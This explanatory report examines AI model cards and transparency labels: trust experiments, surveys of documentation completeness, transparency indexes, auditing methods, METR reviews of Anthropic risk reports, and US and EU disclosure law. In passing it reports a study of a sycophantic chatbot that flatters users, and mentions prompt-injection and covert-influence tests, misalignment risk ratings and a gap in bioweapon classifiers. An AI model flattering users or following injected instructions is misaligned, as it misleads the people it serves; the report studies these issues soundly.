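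Before they started, each of the five groups of participants received a different introduction. One group saw no examples. Three saw example predictions, which were confident for one group, unconfident for another and one of each for the third. The fifth also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph slightly could change the prediction a lot, even though the lesion was the same. This kind of fact belongs in the limitations section of a model card.

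The warning had small and inconsistent effects. On some measures of trust in individual predictions, people who received it differed from people who saw no examples. On a general questionnaire about trust in the system, the differences disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how trusting people were at the start. It made no difference whether the examples showed the system at its best or its worst.

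Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had read beforehand. The set of cases a person received, out of five, explained about 31% of the variation in how closely trust matched performance, and the introductions explained about another 3%. This comparison probably exaggerates the importance of experience, because the sets differed in how often the system was right. Someone who rated every prediction at 70 out of 100 would be well calibrated on one set and poorly calibrated on another without having learned anything. The sets explained about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introductions explained about 5%.

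People's trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. This is unsurprising, because participants, unlike the researchers, did not know the correct diagnoses. Many users of medical AI are in the same position, since someone wrongly told that a mole is harmless may not find out for months.

The experiment meets two of the three requirements for showing overtrust, since the researchers knew what participants had read and how accurate the system was. It doesn't meet the third, because participants only rated predictions and never had to act on them. They also gave almost identical answers when asked about trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, so the ratings may not measure these separately.

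*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) comes closer, because it measured influence as well as trust. Participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters people and agrees with them too readily. Some saw no label, some saw a notice that they were talking to an AI, and others saw a warning about sycophancy or its effects.

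The basic notice had no measurable effect. Both more explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot and made people less likely to say they would return to it. The largest effect, on moral trust, was 0.18 standard deviations, which would put a typical person who saw the warning at about the 43rd percentile of the group that saw no label. But the warnings had only a limited effect on how far people accepted the chatbot's advice, and they did not change how understood and cared for people felt.

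In this case, people largely followed the advice of a chatbot with a known fault despite an accurate warning. The label did not cause the overtrust, but it did little to reduce it. A company that measured only trust ratings could have reported that its warning worked.

### When people trust a good system too little

Extra trust can be useful, because people also underuse good systems. In the lemons game, they did so even when the label identified a good system with certainty. Pfeuffer's participants trusted unlabelled products about as much as yellow-labelled ones, which would be too little for an excellent product. An accurate green label would correct that, and an accurate red label would correct excessive trust in a poor product.

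A little evidence suggests that certification can help in this way. OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, summarises research in which people using an unreliable system followed its correct advice more often when it had a certificate. They also felt more let down when a certified system turned out to be unreliable. The first result is encouraging, but it would also occur if the certificate made people follow all advice more often. Showing that the certificate helped overall would also require data on how often people followed the system's wrong advice.

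Information about a system's weaknesses can lower trust too much. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested whether examining an AI system's mistakes would help people rely on it when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. The system judged whether reviews came from real experience. The exercise did not help, and people who saw the system's weaknesses early underestimated its performance and relied on it less. The researchers suggest that people overestimating their own ability may have made this worse. The warning in the woodpecker experiment, by contrast, named the exact birds that the AI confused.

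Specific information can improve decisions more than a seal can. Suppose a model is right 96% of the time for group A and 76% for group B, while a doctor is right 85% of the time for both. If the groups are the same size, a seal that persuades the doctor to rely on the model for everyone raises overall accuracy only from 85% to 86%, because decisions improve for group A but get worse for group B. If a label gives both of the model's figures and the doctor uses the model only for group A, overall accuracy rises to 90.5%.

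## Whether labels are complete and true

A doctor can rely on the model for group A and ignore it for group B only if the label gives the model's true accuracy for both groups. The developer might publish no label, or publish one without results by group. It might report only the 96% for group A, or give a false figure for group B, such as 90% when the true figure is 76%.

Anyone can notice a missing label, and a reader with a list of what a label should contain can notice an empty field. Selective reporting is harder to spot because everything on the label is true. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and its developer tests it ten times, with 100 new questions each time. Luck alone typically moves each score about 4 points up or down. If the developer publishes only the best of the ten, the label will show about 86% on average, and readers can't tell that this is too high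 without seeing the other nine scores. To detect a false statement, someone has to repeat the test or check the developer's records.

Most surveys of published AI labels look for the first two faults, because software can check for them in thousands of documents at once.

### What developers leave out of model cards

The oldest large survey is by Liang and colleagues, who also ran the experiment on downloads. They looked at all 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022 and found that 32,111 had a model card (42.8%, although the paper gives 44.2%). Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so missing cards affected fewer people than the count of models suggests.

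Empty fields were a bigger problem. Liang and colleagues used software to search each card for keywords that would indicate the standard sections.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Including models without cards, only about one model in 13 had a limitations section. Some of these sections contained little. Among the 100 most-downloaded models, 89.2% of the limitations sections included disclaimers, such as a warning that the model was "not intended for production". The evaluation sections tended to give one result for the whole test set, an average that hides the results for individual groups.

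Of the 639 environmental sections, 542 use the exact template wording of model-building software, which apparently generated them. Developers evidently don't mind disclosing this information when it takes them no effort.

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) rated 100 Hugging Face model cards on 11 topics, marking each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's design, its test metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65% covered safety tests and about 60% covered bias, often superficially, and only about 20% covered how to interpret the model's workings.

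The figures for evaluation, 15% of cards and then over 90% three years later, are not directly comparable. Mamirov and colleagues rated a small, varied sample and counted a topic even if a card only mentioned it, whereas Liang and colleagues looked for sections in every card on the site. Mamirov and colleagues also found 947 different section names in their 100 cards, including 97 for usage information. A keyword search will miss some sections when names vary this much, so the 2022 figures may be somewhat too low.

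*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* covers the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card (99.6%), and 376 (75.2%) had what the paper calls "safety-specific fields". The 75.2% figure seems to come from a search for safety-related keywords, which would count disclaimers as well as test results. The paper also says that many safety sections offer only general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing any test. The share of cards with useful safety information is therefore probably well below 75%.

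Among these 500 models, downloads had almost no correlation with how much the card covered safety and rules for use. Coverage varied more by developer. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. This is consistent with the 2022 finding that popular models have fuller cards, because all 500 models are popular.

Surveys of popular models make documentation look more common than it is. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, counted all 3.03 million public models on Hugging Face in September 2026 and found a card file for 66.4%. They checked only that the file existed, so some of these cards may be almost blank. They also cite a survey in which 86% of the 100 most-downloaded datasets had documentation, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. But even the cards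 for popular datasets often lack important information. In another survey they cite, only 3.47% of 11,682 popular dataset cards described where the data came from, and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations.

### Seven fields that were always empty

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its datasets, licence and source code. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated these lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. They used a tool from the software security organisation OWASP that builds each list from the model's card and files and scores it for completeness.

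The average score was 54.3 out of 100. The fields that normally come from the model card scored lowest, averaging 19.5%. The lists named a dataset for 39.4% of models, technical limitations for 16.7% and safety risks for 9.8%. Seven fields were empty for every model, including intended use, ethical considerations, test metrics and information about training.

Those seven zeros almost certainly come from a fault in the tool rather than gaps in the cards. Liang and colleagues found training sections in 74.3% of cards, and Mamirov and colleagues found test metrics in nearly all the cards they read. Even if only one model in 1,000 had stated its intended use in a form the tool could recognise, about 98 of the lists would have included it. A count of zero suggests that the tool was not finding or recording this information.

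The tool can also make a list look fuller than it is. Nearly every list had a model description, but Erfan and colleagues found that only 211 descriptions (0.2%) contained more than placeholder text.

OWASP's *AIBOM Generator* page lists an optional setting that uses AI to find richer information, but Erfan and colleagues do not mention using it. They acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may have affected which fields appear. They inspected 100 of the lists by hand, but compared them with the tool's own score reports. Comparing them with the original cards would have shown whether developers had left the fields empty.

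The zeros still matter to a company that wants to screen hundreds of models with software, because the software can't use a statement of intended use that it can't find. In *ALOHA*, D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues (2025) tried a similar tool on 312 models and reported related problems with incomplete information and cards that follow no standard layout.

Comparisons within the survey are more reliable than its totals because the same tool processed every model. Of the models that linked to a research paper and named a dataset, 49% had technical limitations listed, compared with 7% of models that did neither. Developers who document one thing apparently tend to document others, though researchers may also write cards in a style that is easier for the tool to process.

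### What developers claim about the law

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues collected their data in September 2026, a month after the European Commission gained the power to fine developers who don't comply. They searched more than 4.2 million model, dataset and application cards and found that 1,394 (0.033%) mentioned the Act.

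The other 99.97% do not necessarily break the law. Many of the models are not general-purpose, free open-source models are exempt from some of the requirements, and a card can contain the required facts without naming the Act. Of the 1,012 model cards that did refer to the Act, 955 made statements about compliance or who was responsible for it, typically in a sentence or a short paragraph. Some developers declared that they complied, and others passed the responsibility to users. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues observe that these statements focus on who is responsible rather than on how anyone complies.

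The survey also found that one developer had misstated the Act. The developer wrote that the Act's rules for general-purpose models did not cover a model because its training had used less computing power than the Act's threshold. The Act's definition has no such threshold. The threshold appears only in non-binding guidelines from the Commission. The developer's conclusion may still be right, but a reader would need to know the law quite well to notice the error.

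### Faults that surveys rarely catch

| Survey | No label | Empty fields | Selective reporting | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Yes | Yes, by keyword | Only hints, such as missing results by group | No |
| Mamirov and colleagues, 100 cards | No, because every model in the sample had a card | Yes | Only hints, such as superficial answers | No |
| *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* | Yes | Partly, by keyword | No | No |
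| Erfan and colleagues | No | Only fields the tool can read | No | No |
| Mojica-Hanke and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Only mistakes about the AI Act |

A card can pass these checks and still leave out the most important information. The model that Huang, Brooks and Mace describe was trained on data from a collection containing child sexual abuse material. Its card had a warning about "disturbing content", so a survey that looked for warnings would have counted one as present. People downloaded the model more than a million times in September 2024.

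None of the five surveys involved running a model to check its published scores. The closest evidence comes from Jiang and others, mentioned earlier, who found a significant gap between the performance that providers claimed and what independent users got. The gap could come from false figures, selective figures, or differences in users' data, and each would need a different remedy.

Some false statements are accidents. The first version of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 stated that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a test of running a simulated business, at its "max" effort setting. It did best at "high", and Anthropic corrected the error two days later, along with the mislabelled charts. A mistake like this is easier to catch in a card that thousands of people read than in one for a model with 100 downloads.

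### What system cards contain, and when they appear

The most powerful models have much longer documents. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, is more than 200 pages long, according to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is 28,000 words long, according to the website Free Systems. That would take about two hours to read at an ordinary pace.

Judging by Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's November card covers much the same areas as the September one, from catastrophic risk to the model's possible welfare. The November card opens with a summary of the model's training, and its section on catastrophic risk includes a report by the independent evaluator METR on the model's capabilities. The agent tests include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and attempts to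 use the model for covert influence campaigns.

A long card can still leave out basic facts. The card for Claude Fable 5 has 319 pages, yet the news article *Behold Mythos!* lists the model's size, design, training data and training methods as undisclosed. The model card proposed in 2018 was much shorter but included a heading for training data.

Timing affects who can use a card. Anthropic published the 319-page system card for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, the same day it announced the model. Customers who start using a model on launch day won't have read a card that long first. Many will rely on reviewers, who also need time. Mowshowitz's review of the Fable 5.2 card appeared on 11 November, two days after Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the model.

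A company can also disclose important facts after it publishes the card, as OpenAI did with its caution about its GPT-6 Astra tests. Some customers had presumably already decided to use the model by then. Publishing the card a week or two before the model can reduce this problem, though it would also give competitors early notice of what the company was about to release.

### Scoring companies on what they disclose

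The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models and about how they build and distribute them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. The researchers asked each company to report on its own practices, and gathered the information themselves for the six that did not.

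| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, how people use their models and the effects of that use. They usually published tests of capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much of its test material was also in its training data, which casts some doubt on the test results.

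The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* acknowledges that a change in the scoring criteria may explain part of the fall. Participation changed too. In 2024, 14 companies wrote reports for the index, each revealing new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 criteria. In 2025, several important companies did not write one.

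Some companies did become more secretive, regardless of the change in criteria. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, though it remained among the three most open companies. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and the new criteria alone probably don't explain so large a drop.

The *AI Transparency Atlas* gave documentation for xAI's models a score of about 80%, among its best results, whereas the company scored 14 out of 100 in the index. Besides reading the 100 cards, Mamirov and colleagues built an automated system and used it to score 50 models. The system searches the web for a model's documentation, and three language models decide by majority vote how complete it is.

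The two scores measure different things. Tests of safety and major risks make up 45% of the Atlas score, and data only 15%. In the index, 34 of the criteria concern the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, and others concern what happens after release. A company that publishes many safety tests but little about its training could therefore do well on the Atlas score and badly on the index. The automated judges may also have given scores that were too high. All three used the same search results, so they could easily make the same mistake, and a majority vote would not correct it.

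A claim that a card is "80% complete" therefore means little without a list of the facts the card should contain. Even the Atlas found large gaps in some areas. Tests for deceptive behaviour were worth up to four points per model, and the 50 models lost 148 of the possible 200 points, while on child safety they lost 116 of 200.

### Why two companies' cards are hard to compare

In 2025, Mamirov and colleagues compared model documents from five companies and found that they emphasised different subjects. Google's document for Gemini 3 covered training data and sustainability, while xAI's concentrated on whether Grok 4.1 refuses harmful requests and resists attacks. Meta wrote about Llama 4's environmental footprint, OpenAI reported the most extensive safety tests for GPT-5, and Anthropic examined the welfare of Claude 4.5 and how it works internally. A buyer comparing models on energy use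 or child safety may therefore find detailed information in one document and none in another.

Matching headings don't make labels comparable if the tests behind them differ. Suppose two companies sell equally secure models, whose safeguards fail against 1% of simple attempts to bypass them and 20% of sophisticated ones. If the first company's test is 90% simple attempts and 10% sophisticated ones, it will report a failure rate of 2.9%. If the second company's test is half simple and half sophisticated, it will report 10.5%. The second model will look more than three times worse only because its maker used a harder test.

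An attack's reported success rate also depends on the number of tries. An attack that works 5% of the time on a single try will succeed at least once in ten tries about 40% of the time, if the tries are independent. Two companies could therefore truthfully report 5% and 40% for the same weakness.

Companies also define their own risk categories. Anthropic assesses catastrophic risk under its own safety policy, so a statement that a model falls below a threshold depends on where Anthropic set it. Mowshowitz's review objects to Anthropic's treatment of one category under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". Most buyers would struggle to judge who is right, and would probably not find a category with the same definition in another company's card.

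Mamirov and colleagues suggest that every developer of a high-impact model fill in the same 20 to 30 essential fields, including the exact names of the main tests. This would make it much easier to find the same facts about each model. To make the scores comparable, developers would also have to agree on the version of each test, the number of tries and which safeguards were switched on.

### Whether developers have good reasons for silence

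Developers may withhold information to protect trade secrets. Mamirov and colleagues note that detailed documentation can reveal a company's training methods, data sources and design choices to its competitors. This is a plausible reason not to publish a full account of the training data, but a poor reason to leave out accuracy by group, because knowing that a model is right 76% of the time for group B doesn't show a competitor how to build it.

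IBM disclosed six things that no other company in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* did, which suggests that secrecy isn't essential in this business. But IBM may be under different pressures from some of the others. In the same index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned around five times as many points for disclosing data, computing power and other resources as the remaining nine did. Business customers may insist on more information than consumers do, and their suppliers may have less to lose by providing it.

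Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the "data recipe" that the standard definition of open source asks for. Companies that release a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, have already given competitors the finished product, but a recipe could still help a competitor build a better one. Protecting trade secrets might therefore explain the missing recipes, though fear of lawsuits would explain them equally well.

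That fear is reasonable. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion, and that copyright litigation over AI continues. The settlement is 600,000 times the maximum penalty for a single violation of California's training-data law. Legal risk therefore explains very well why companies withhold information about training data, but it justifies doing so only from the company's point of view. A fact that might lose a lawsuit is often one that the people whose work or personal details are in the data would most like to know. Legal risk explains little about why companies withhold their energy use.

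Security is a better reason for keeping certain details private, because criminals could copy a successful attack if a company published its exact wording. But companies disclose tests of dangerous capabilities more readily than training compute or usage figures, even though the latter would be of little use to an attacker. This suggests that security isn't their main concern. A company can also report how many attacks it tried, how often they succeeded and who ran the test without publishing the attacks. It could show the remaining details in confidence to an outside reviewer.

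The work involved is a fair excuse for a hobbyist who shares a small model, though the detailed cards that Liang and colleagues added to Hugging Face took only about 40 minutes each. Reporting results by group takes more work, because it requires a larger test set and information about the people in it. A company that can produce a 319-page system card presumably has the resources to do this.

All these reasons existed in 2023, when Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores among the six companies in every edition of the index. By 2025 they had the two lowest. Competition and lawsuits have grown since 2023 and may explain some of the change, but they also affected AI21 Labs, whose score rose from 25 to 66 over the same period. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's score mostly reflects how much it prioritizes transparency.

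## How labels are to be audited and kept up to date

A model card can become false even when the company that wrote it cares about transparency, because AI systems and the people who depend on them change after release. Someone has to notice these changes and correct the card, and buyers may want an outsider to check that this has been done.

### How a true card becomes false

Suppose a hospital starts using the model from the earlier examples to read scans in January. According to the vendor's card, the model is right for 96% of group A and 76% of group B. Nine in ten of the hospital's patients belong to group A, the same share as in the vendor's test, so the card's overall figure of 94% is also correct for this hospital. The model also refers unclear scans to a doctor, according to the card.

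In March, the hospital takes over a clinic across the city, and group B's share of its patients rises from 10% to 30%. The software is exactly as it was, but its accuracy at the hospital is now:

0.7 × 96 + 0.3 × 76 = 90%

In May, the vendor retrains the model on new scans. Accuracy rises to 97% for group A and falls to 70% for group B. Overall accuracy rises from 94% to 94.3% on the vendor's test, where group A still makes up nine-tenths of the patients, but falls from 90% to 88.9% at the hospital. If the vendor updated only the overall figure, the hospital would read about an improvement even though the model had become less accurate for its own patients.

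In June, the vendor changes the tool's instructions so that it judges every scan, because customers had complained about how many it referred back to them. The model has not changed since May, so a rule requiring a new card for each new model would not apply. By July, the January card is wrong about the tool's overall accuracy at this hospital, its accuracy for both groups and its handling of unclear scans.

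The hospital knows about its new clinic and the vendor knows about the retraining, but they may not tell each other. If the tool runs on the vendor's servers, the hospital may not notice that the model has changed. To keep the card accurate, the vendor would have to announce every change it makes to the system, and the hospital would have to keep testing the system on current patients.

Documents about the most capable models can go out of date even faster. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report estimating the danger from its models as a whole. By the time the outside evaluator METR published a review of one section in May, Anthropic had introduced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report's claims do not apply to that model. In its next report, in August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk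 of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Any customer who had relied on the February rating needed to reconsider it after six months.

Allison-Hope and Wallace recommend that AI companies report on a regular schedule and use the same methods each time, so that readers can follow their performance. Anthropic now reports regularly, but its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists revised thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Readers who compare these sections with those in an earlier report have to work out whether the risk changed or only the threshold.

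### What different checks would catch

The table shows which problems each of five kinds of check could reveal at the hospital. The first problem column covers a hypothetical case in which the vendor invented a figure of 90% for group B when the true figure was 76%.

| Check | Invented figure | Retrained model | Different patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement by the vendor | No, though it makes lying riskier | Only if the statement names the version | No |
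| Document review | Only if other records contradict it | Only if dates or versions don't match | No |
| Re-running the tests | Yes | Yes, if the auditor tests the version in use | Only with the hospital's own data |
| Surveillance after certification | Yes, if it includes new tests | Yes, at the next check | Only with the hospital's own data |
| Technical proof | Yes, if the proof covers the score | Yes | No |

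A named person at the company can sign a statement that the label's figures are accurate for a particular version on a particular date, which takes almost no time or money. Customers and regulators then know whom to hold responsible if the figures turn out to be invented, and a hospital can check the version number to see whether its software is newer than its card. But the signature doesn't catch honest mistakes, because someone who believes a wrong figure will still sign.

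In a document review, an outside expert reads the company's account and looks for claims that do not follow from the evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers with only this access can find flaws in an argument but cannot detect incorrect test results.

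Finding gaps in a developer's argument is still useful. In its review of the February report, METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating it fully. It also cited its own work on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys. Reviewers can help more if they see a draft. Anthropic shared drafts with METR for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and revised them several times in response. The August 2026 report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which might catch slips but is hardly independent.

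An auditor can expose a large overstatement by re-running the tests on a small sample. If the vendor claims 90% accuracy for group B, the model should give about 90 correct answers, give or take six, on 100 new patients from that group. A result of 76 would leave little doubt that the claim was false. Smaller changes require many more patients to detect. The auditor would need about 1,200 to have an 80% chance of noticing that overall accuracy had slipped from 94% to 92%. The auditor also needs access to the version that customers use, and fresh cases, because the vendor may have trained the model on the old ones.

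Surveillance after certification means repeating the checks. With one audit a year, a change made on a random day will go unnoticed for six months on average, and a vendor that updates its model monthly will release twelve versions between audits. A better scheme would also require a new test after each retraining.

Some failures can be found only by inspecting the system in operation. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has used classifiers, programs that block help with biological weapons, since May 2025. Until April 2026, they did not run on its contractors' chats. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report, says Anthropic itself had not noticed the gap earlier. An auditor who tested the public product would have found the classifiers working, and would have needed records of where they were running to discover the gap.

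A technical proof can tie a test result to one exact model. It works roughly as follows:

1. Software computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from the file that contains the model. Changing even one number in the model changes the fingerprint.
2. The test runs in a protected part of a computer chip, where the vendor cannot secretly alter it.
3. The chip signs a record of the model's fingerprint, the test data's fingerprint and the score.
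4. The buyer checks that the model it received has the same fingerprint.

Erfan and colleagues describe several research systems of this kind. Laminator produces signed "property cards" for models, AICert ties a model to its training settings and data, and Atlas records a model's history in a log that makes later tampering visible. With such a proof, the hospital would find in May that the fingerprint no longer matched and the card described an older model.

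The proof would be just as valid for an easy test as for a hard one, so a vendor could still choose the test that suits it. The proof would also fail to detect the June change unless the fingerprint covered the tool's instructions as well as the model. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the hospital has no file to check, so the vendor would have to prove which model the servers were running.

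### How METR corrected an impression

METR's later work on the August risk report shows how much a review depends on access. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less definite. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

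Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a twofold speedup. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in that assessment.

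To investigate further, METR examined internal training data and test scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main analysis of test scores gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

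METR therefore did not prove Anthropic's statement false, since a factor of 1.97 is less than two and the true factor could be much lower or higher. METR did correct the impression given by the public wording, which was more confident than Anthropic's private view. This was selective reporting, which surveys of published cards can hardly detect. METR found it by comparing the public and private versions.

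Members of the public can't repeat that comparison. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could disclose that redactions existed and whether they mattered to its conclusions, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Trusting an outside evaluator is probably safer than trusting the company alone, although an evaluator that hopes for similar access again has some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

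The correction was also slow. METR published its review on 5 November, twelve weeks after Anthropic published its report on 14 August. The estimates kept changing in the meantime. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. A later card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7, and METR's figure of 1.9 followed. Some of the increase came from adding data on unreleased models, so not all of it reflects faster research.

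On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's review may have contributed to this, but Cotra notes that in the days before the review appeared, Anthropic had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### What the law requires in December 2026

METR could do this work only because Anthropic agreed to it. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups argued that voluntary openness reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow", and that audits should be compulsory and independent. Current laws mostly require companies to publish or keep documents, and few require audits.

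| Law | What developers must publish | What triggers an update | Who checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | A summary of the training data | Relevant changes to the model | The EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | A new or substantially modified model; a yearly review of the framework | The attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
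| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A safety framework | A yearly review of the framework | A state oversight office; the attorney general can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The EU requires AI developers to write much more documentation than they have to publish. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues explain that developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation, instructions for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form for the first two. Developers that sign the code promise to update the form when the model changes and to keep old versions for ten years. The form separates the facts meant for regulators from those meant for business customers, and ordinary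 users have no right to see either. Business customers who ask for information should normally get an answer within 14 days.

Signing the code is optional, and Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* notes that a signature is not conclusive evidence that a developer complies with the Act. The AI Office can demand the documents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers that break the rules or supply misleading information. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, developers have until 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025.

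The Act's rules for high-risk systems would do more for the hospital, but the EU has postponed them. The law firm Garrigues gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The hospital's scan reader would probably fall under the later date. Its vendor would then have to keep the technical documentation up to date and have the system reassessed after any substantial modification it had not planned for. For most of the listed uses, the provider may do the assessment itself.

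Vendors of high-risk systems will also have to supply instructions for use. Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in healthcare AI*, divide these into 12 sections, including one on planned changes and one that covers the system's expected lifetime. They asked 812 managers, health workers, patients and IT staff where in the instructions they would look for answers to various concerns, and found that some information might be hard to locate. The 24 concerns came from a review of 105 earlier studies, and none was about what happens when the vendor updates the device. Patients and staff may rarely think of this, or researchers may rarely ask about it, but either way a hospital should not count on its staff to raise it.

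California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage risks. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. With each new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets, but must describe and justify the redactions. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

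New York's RAISE Act is similar. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, reports that it applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days. Both states' maximum fines are small for companies of this size. A firm with €10 billion in worldwide sales could be fined up to €300 million in the EU, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

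Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the only one of the three state laws that requires routine outside audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Yearly audits are infrequent for this industry, however. Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026, so an annual auditor would often be examining records of models the company had already replaced.

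None of these state laws would help the hospital in the example. They concern the most powerful models and dangers such as mass casualties, but the hospital's vendor sells an ordinary diagnostic tool that has become worse for group B. The federal rule that required model cards for such tools in certified health records ends on 28 December.

Congress has considered broader disclosure rules. On 24 September, senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford introduced a bipartisan transparency bill that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). A separate House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have the commission decide what developers of the largest models must disclose (Bloomberg Government, *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*).

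The House bill addresses one cause of outdated cards, changes made by companies that build on another developer's model. According to Alston & Bird, a company that builds on a covered model would have to link to the original developer's disclosures and follow the commission's rules on any significant changes or retraining it does. The bill creates no new penalties and relies on the commission's existing powers.

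Another House proposal could remove some existing duties. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks but bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. If Congress passed it in 2027, Illinois might have to wait until 2030 for its first audit. All bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their supporters will probably have to start again.

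### Certificates that expire and a label for bank data

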